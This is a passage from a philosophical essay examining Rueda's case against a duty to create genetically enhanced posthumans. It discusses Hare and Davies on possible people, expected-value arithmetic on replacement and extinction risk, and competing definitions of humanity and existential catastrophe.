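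Davies (1984), in *The Conception of Possible People*, rejects this. In one of Hare's cases, a couple can either continue a pregnancy that will probably produce a severely disabled child, or end it and have a healthy child later. Hare weighs the interests of both possible children, including the one who will never exist. Davies would compare the two outcomes, counting only the interests of the people who exist in each. Conceiving a child cannot make that child better off, because without conception the child would not have existed to be worse off. Davies concludes that it is wrong to conceive a child whose life would be intolerable, but morally neutral to create a happy one. If so, there is no duty to create posthumans, however happy they would be.

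*Introduction*, an essay on utilitarianism and interests, takes a position between these two, that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. On this view, people could benefit posthumans by creating them but would harm nobody by declining to. The benefit might be a reason to create them, but many utilitarians would not accept even that. The essay quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who describes them as "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

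Rueda could drop the claim about interests and argue only that a world with more happiness is better. That avoids Davies's objection, but it requires impersonal reasons, which do not depend on anyone's being better or worse off. Savulescu and Kahane think one of the two best objections to procreative beneficence is that it is committed to such reasons.

Hare's view also supports self-extinction less than it may seem to. If possible posthumans have an interest in existing, so do the possible humans whose place they would take. When we cannot create everyone, Hare tells us to imagine living each of the possible lives in turn, with a blank for each person we leave out. In the example above, creating only posthumans would mean 6 billion excellent lives and 10 billion blanks. We might choose that over 10 billion ordinary lives and 6 billion blanks, but if both populations could exist, it would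 be better to create both and leave no blanks.

Hare's theory supports Rueda's case more than Rueda notices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that the theory weighs people's preferences, and that Hare thought we should create possible people if this would increase the total satisfaction of preferences, other things being equal. Preference utilitarians can therefore accept duties to possible people, and the objection that Rueda considers fails against them unless they count only the preferences of beings who already exist.

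### A new species as a side effect

Many supporters of enhancement do not want to create a new species. The philosopher Nick Agar, for example, rejects radical enhancement because it could cut people off from experiences that give human lives their meaning. But moderate enhancements might also add up to a new species in the very long run. Rueda suggests that supporters who think this would be bad could appeal to a version of the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, an action with a bad effect can be permissible if the person foresees the effect but does not intend it. The usual example is a doctor who relieves a dying patient's pain with a drug that may also shorten the patient's life. Thomas and Hannah could likewise say that they intend only to have a healthy, musical child, even if millions of such choices eventually end the human species.

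Rueda argues that longtermism makes the defence hard to sustain. Longtermists judge actions partly by their effects on the distant future, intended or not, and the end of the human species would be an enormous effect. The doctrine of double effect, as philosophers usually state it, also requires the good effect to be important enough to justify the bad one. Supporters therefore cannot exclude the end of the species from the assessment by calling it a side effect. They would have to argue that it is unlikely, that it would not be bad, or that the benefits outweigh it.

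If a new species could arise only under strict control of reproduction, as Kornienko suggests, parents who chose freely would probably never create one by accident. Rueda does not discuss how much control would be necessary. He allows that even moderate enhancement might lead to a new species and leaves the problem to future research.

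## Why Rueda rejects the duty, and what follows for existential risk

Rueda takes the duty to create posthumans seriously because it rests on beneficence, but thinks that other moral reasons outweigh it. These are that replacing a whole species would be difficult, that it would be unfair to the generations who would bear the burden, and that we don't know what posthumans would value. Rueda considers replies to each of these three objections and finds all the replies weak.

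### Refusal, division and coexistence

Replacing humanity would require nearly everyone to cooperate for many generations, and Rueda expects large parts of the population to refuse. Posthumans would then live alongside humans instead of replacing them. Enhancement might also create new hierarchies and widen existing inequalities, especially if only some people could get it. Rueda doesn't predict whether the two species would live in peace, and perhaps even benefit each other, or whether one would dominate the other or try to destroy it. Hare, whose arguments about possible people support the duty, also held that we must count the unhappiness caused in reaching a better population.

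A defender of the duty could reply that some of the disruption is avoidable, and that a world with both species might still be better than one without posthumans. Rueda answers that a mixed world would not satisfy the principle, whose goal is to replace human existence completely. Even a mixed world would require radical enhancement on a huge scale. But the point about replacement works only against the most demanding version of the duty. As Rueda words it, the principle requires a more valuable posthuman existence but does not require humans to disappear. A utilitarian should also prefer a mixed world whenever the planet has room for both populations. Refusal therefore counts heavily against a duty of self-extinction, but much less against a duty to create some posthumans.

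Kornienko responds to Rueda's paper only in a footnote, which questions the biology and does not discuss these objections, but the rest of the article bears on them. Kornienko doubts that enhanced people would form a hostile group, since mathematicians and professional basketball players also have abilities far above average and have not founded supremacist movements. Kornienko considers greater inequality more likely, but notes that the richest 1% of Americans already outlive the poorest 1% by about 12 years and that expensive technologies usually become cheaper.

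The comparison with mathematicians is not very reassuring, because mathematicians can have children with anyone, while posthumans could not. Posthumans could also do harm without being hostile. Kornienko notes that there is no substantial evidence that *Homo sapiens* killed off the Neanderthals through massive violence. The Neanderthals seem to have disappeared gradually, through competition for resources, poorer adaptation to a changing climate and interbreeding.

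Kornienko's account of how a new species could arise makes the problem of refusal worse. Scientists could make enhanced people unable to have children with anyone else, for example by altering the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other. Such a change would not benefit the child. Thomas and Hannah's daughter might play the violin beautifully but could have children only with the few people who carried the same change. Kornienko expects that parents would not choose it and governments would ban it, as they would any involuntary sterilisation. If a new species depended on such changes, its planners would probably have to use force.

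### Costs now for uncertain benefits later

The second objection is that earlier generations would bear the burdens of producing benefits that only posthumans would fully enjoy. Money spent on enhancing the world's population would not be available to reduce poverty or limit climate change. People would also live through the social disruption it caused, and laboratory animals would suffer in the research.

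Rueda considers two replies. The first is that humans and transhumans would also gain from better genes along the way, even if they gained less than posthumans. The second is that a utilitarian who cares only about total well-being could accept large sacrifices if posthuman lives were good enough and continued long enough. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", written in the voice of a posthuman, describes the best moment of a human life as "a beckoning scintilla at most" of what posthumans have.

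Rueda answers that posthumans may never exist. An asteroid, an ecological collapse or a nuclear war could end the project halfway, after many generations had made sacrifices for it. Rueda says that taking this risk might be both inequitable and irrational. The charge of inequity will not persuade a strict utilitarian, but it may be decisive for anyone who cares about fairness, since posthumans could never compensate the people who made the sacrifices. Utilitarians do have to answer the charge of irrationality, which depends on the probabilities and the values at stake.

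In the earlier invented example, each generation of humans yields 10 units of well-being, and each generation of posthumans who replace them yields 12. Over 10,000 generations, replacement would gain 20,000 units. Suppose the transition reduces well-being by 40 units, as much as four human generations yield. The expected gain exceeds this loss if the chance of success is greater than 40 in 20,000, or 0.2%. Rueda says that even many utilitarians would reject an action that will probably fail. But a utilitarian who multiplies each outcome's value by its probability would accept any chance of success above 0.2%.

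The asteroid would end a human future too, so it gives no reason to prefer staying human, except that the 40 units would be wasted. Such dangers matter more if they shorten the expected future. With only 100 generations to come, the gain would be 200 units, and the chance of success would have to exceed 20%.

The case changes if the attempt might end humanity and leave no successor. A harmful edit might spread widely before anyone noticed, or humans and posthumans might fight a war that neither survived. If extinction came at the start, the loss would be the whole human future of 100,000 units, five times the gain from success. A chance of extinction one fifth as large as the chance of success therefore cancels the expected gain. For example, a 10% chance of success gives an expected gain of 2,000 units, and a 2% chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 2,000, so the programme would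 have a net loss of the 40 units used for the transition.

This ratio stays the same however long the future lasts, because a longer future increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion, but it does depend on how much better the posthuman world would be. If posthumans yielded 20 units per generation, extinction would have to be about as likely as success to cancel the gain.

On the same figures, a longtermist who accepts the goal still has reason not to hurry. Postponing a successful replacement by ten generations would lose 20 units, but if the delay reduced the risk of extinction by just a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 100.

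### Would posthumans value what we value?

Cheaper and safer techniques would weaken both of these objections but do little to answer Rueda's third, which concerns the goal itself. Rueda calls it the alignment problem: what present people want for posthumans may not match what posthumans would want for themselves. Moral views already change between human generations, which creates the anticipatory gap, and a change of species would make them much harder to predict. The philosopher Jonathan Glover concluded that we should not plan utopias for future generations, because they will probably not share our values.

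Rueda also draws on Agar's species-relativism about valuable experiences, the view that what members of one species rightly value "may lack value for the members of another species". For instance, a being who could run a marathon without effort might see no point in finishing one. Agar uses the idea to defend human experiences. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, explains that Agar thinks people should judge radical enhancement by their current values, not those they would have afterwards. Rueda worries instead about the posthumans, who might have little use for the abilities we chose for them.

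One reply is that people already improve the lives of other animals without sharing their values. Rueda points out that scientists can study animals' preferences and bodies, but there are no posthumans to study. Posthumans might also be more autonomous than we are and have many different ideas of a good life.

Another of Bostrom's replies appeals to present human values. People already value intelligence, emotional control, health and long life, so they have reason to want much more of them. Rueda answers with a comparison that Bostrom himself has used. A chimpanzee would struggle to imagine having human abilities, and we are in the same position with posthuman ones. If so, we cannot know what posthumans would come to value. Rueda quotes the philosopher Anders Sandberg's remark that "posthumans may mostly value things we are unable to care about". Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become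 Posthuman*, also rejects Bostrom's reply, arguing that it needs some universal basis for valuing things and that the attempt to provide one fails, leaving the concept of posthumanity with "no moral force".

The chimpanzee comparison proves less than Rueda suggests. Chimpanzees cannot imagine mathematics or opera, but health and freedom from pain are good for them and for us. Rueda's own defence of enhancing children relied on traits that help with almost any plan of life, such as a good memory and patience. Some of these traits might help posthumans too.

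Rueda comes close to this position when discussing capabilities. With Pablo García-Barranquero and Francisco Lara, Rueda argues that enhancement should aim at capabilities more than at welfare, so that people can freely choose the kind of well-being they have reason to value. Posthumans might likewise want the freedom to pursue their own idea of a good life. Rueda doubts this solves the problem, because we do not know which capabilities they would need. Aiming at capabilities would at least leave humans less to guess. But the principle requires posthuman lives to be substantially more valuable than ours, and a good memory and a long life do not guarantee that. The objection is therefore strong against a duty that depends on this comparison, but weaker against the modest aim of leaving healthier descendants.

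Posthumans might also be dissatisfied with their own well-being and seek to replace themselves with something better. Rueda fears an endless spiral of dissatisfaction. A utilitarian could accept the spiral if each species were better off than the last, but every replacement would bring new risks. If each carried a 2% chance of extinction, the chance of extinction over 35 replacements would be about 51%.

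Rueda concludes that radical enhancement for the sake of posthumanity is "a defective ethical aspiration". He also rejects the milder view that self-extinction would be an admirable sacrifice, though not a duty. The objections support this second conclusion less well, because some of them would not apply if a later generation chose freely, could proceed safely and understood its successors well.

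### Is replacement an existential catastrophe?

Rueda calls extinction through enhancement "a puzzling existential risk". It is puzzling because humans would disappear but leave descendants who might live better than they did. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends partly on who counts as human.

Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes his view that if people changed so much that they no longer belonged to *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Bostrom has suggested that permanently ruling out such a change could itself be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents we give rise to. He thinks fulfilling our potential would probably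 involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today".

These definitions could classify some successors differently. Posthumans who were brilliant but indifferent to moral reasons would count as humanity for Bostrom but apparently not for Ord. But if the posthumans were moral agents with excellent lives, the end of *Homo sapiens* would not be a catastrophe under either definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats biological extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. Under the broader definitions, that assumption would be false if humanity had worthy successors.

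The philosopher Émile Torres thinks that these definitions hide what is at stake. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes several kinds of extinction:

- Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever.
- Final extinction occurs if it disappears and leaves no successor.
- Normative extinction occurs if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

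In Torres's example, genetically modified posthumans appear within a generation or two, and the remaining humans then die out. This would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. It could still be normative extinction if the posthumans lacked something important. Rueda's alignment problem therefore matters even to a longtermist who does not mind losing *Homo sapiens*, because we might create the wrong successor.

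In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), Torres calls the wish to replace our species a form of "pro-extinctionism". The label is accurate if "human" means *Homo sapiens*, but it doesn't show that replacement would be bad. Two people who define "human" differently can both oppose "human extinction" while wanting opposite futures. Torres also distinguishes the process of going extinct from the resulting state of being extinct. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres accepts, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On that view, the end of the species would not be bad if everyone freely chose to have no more children.

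A peaceful and voluntary replacement could therefore be terminal extinction without being bad, even on Torres's own view. But someone who holds this view would not count the well-being of people who never exist as a loss, so both the 20,000-unit gain and the 100,000-unit loss would drop out of the calculation above, leaving only the harm to people who lived through the transition. That harm is a good reason to reject the programme, but not a reason to preserve *Homo sapiens* forever.

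Finneron-Burns does offer such a reason. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and argues that it would end if uploaded minds or artificial intelligence replaced us, however well they lived. She thinks it matters to us that humans in particular reason, have culture and flourish, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Her argument is harder to apply to genetic posthumans, who would no longer belong to our species but would have living bodies and descend from us. If the change were gradual, every generation would have raised the next, and it isn't clear when the kinship would end.

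### Enhancement as protection against extinction

Rueda acknowledges in a footnote that enhancement might also make extinction less likely, citing Ingmar Persson and Savulescu's *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Persson and Savulescu argue that people evolved to care about small groups and the near future, while modern technology lets them do enormous harm to strangers and later generations. They therefore want research into moral enhancement, which would strengthen dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice. Brennan notes that they have rejected cognitive enhancement while calling for this research.

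In the invented example, reducing the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point is worth 1,000 units, the same as a 5% chance of successfully creating posthumans. Longtermists therefore have reason to care more about whether enhancement makes people safer than whether it creates a new species.

It is uncertain whether genetic moral enhancement could provide that safety. Edited embryos take about 20 years to become adults, and a dangerous technology could arrive sooner. Enhancement might also have to reach almost everyone, since a few people without it could still cause a disaster. That would require the kind of worldwide participation that Rueda doubts people would agree to. But the aim would be to protect people and their descendants, and that aim would not depend on guessing what a different species would value.

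### How moderate enhancements could add up

Agar distinguishes moderate enhancements, which improve important abilities to levels within or just beyond what is now possible for human beings, from radical ones, which go far beyond it. People who accept only moderate enhancements, as Rueda's objections might suggest they should, could still reach a radical change through a series of moderate steps if each generation treats its own abilities as the new normal. Suppose people now live for 80 years and each generation extends that by 5%. The first step adds four years, and the fifty-second takes the lifespan past 1,000 years.

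Rueda leaves this as an unsolved problem, but Brennan recommends it as a method. Under what Brennan calls weak transhumanism, each generation would take only a moderate step. Some enhancements would come before birth or in early childhood, before a person's values and identity had formed. No one would experience a sudden break with their past self, which is one of Agar's main worries about radical enhancement. If the only available next step were radical, society as a whole would not take it. Brennan grants that the process could eventually produce a new species with little interest in us, but thinks this loss would be acceptable if people's lives improved.

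Brennan's main safeguard is that each generation could debate the next step and decide to stop. The lock-in that Rueda and colleagues warn about may make stopping harder than it sounds. It would also be unclear when to stop, since no single enhancement would clearly turn humans into posthumans. Brennan compares this to asking how many grains of sand make a heap.

Kornienko thinks a new species is unlikely to arise by accident, partly because parents would choose different traits. But if the whole population changed together over a very long time, people in each generation could have children with one another, even if they could not have had them with their distant ancestors.

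Rueda's objections also have less force against this gradual route. No one would have to agree to a plan for replacing humanity. Each generation could benefit from its own enhancements instead of sacrificing for a distant utopia, and parents would be choosing for children whose values they could partly predict. Thomas and Hannah, or their descendants, could therefore reject a duty to create posthumans and still not know when to stop enhancing their children.
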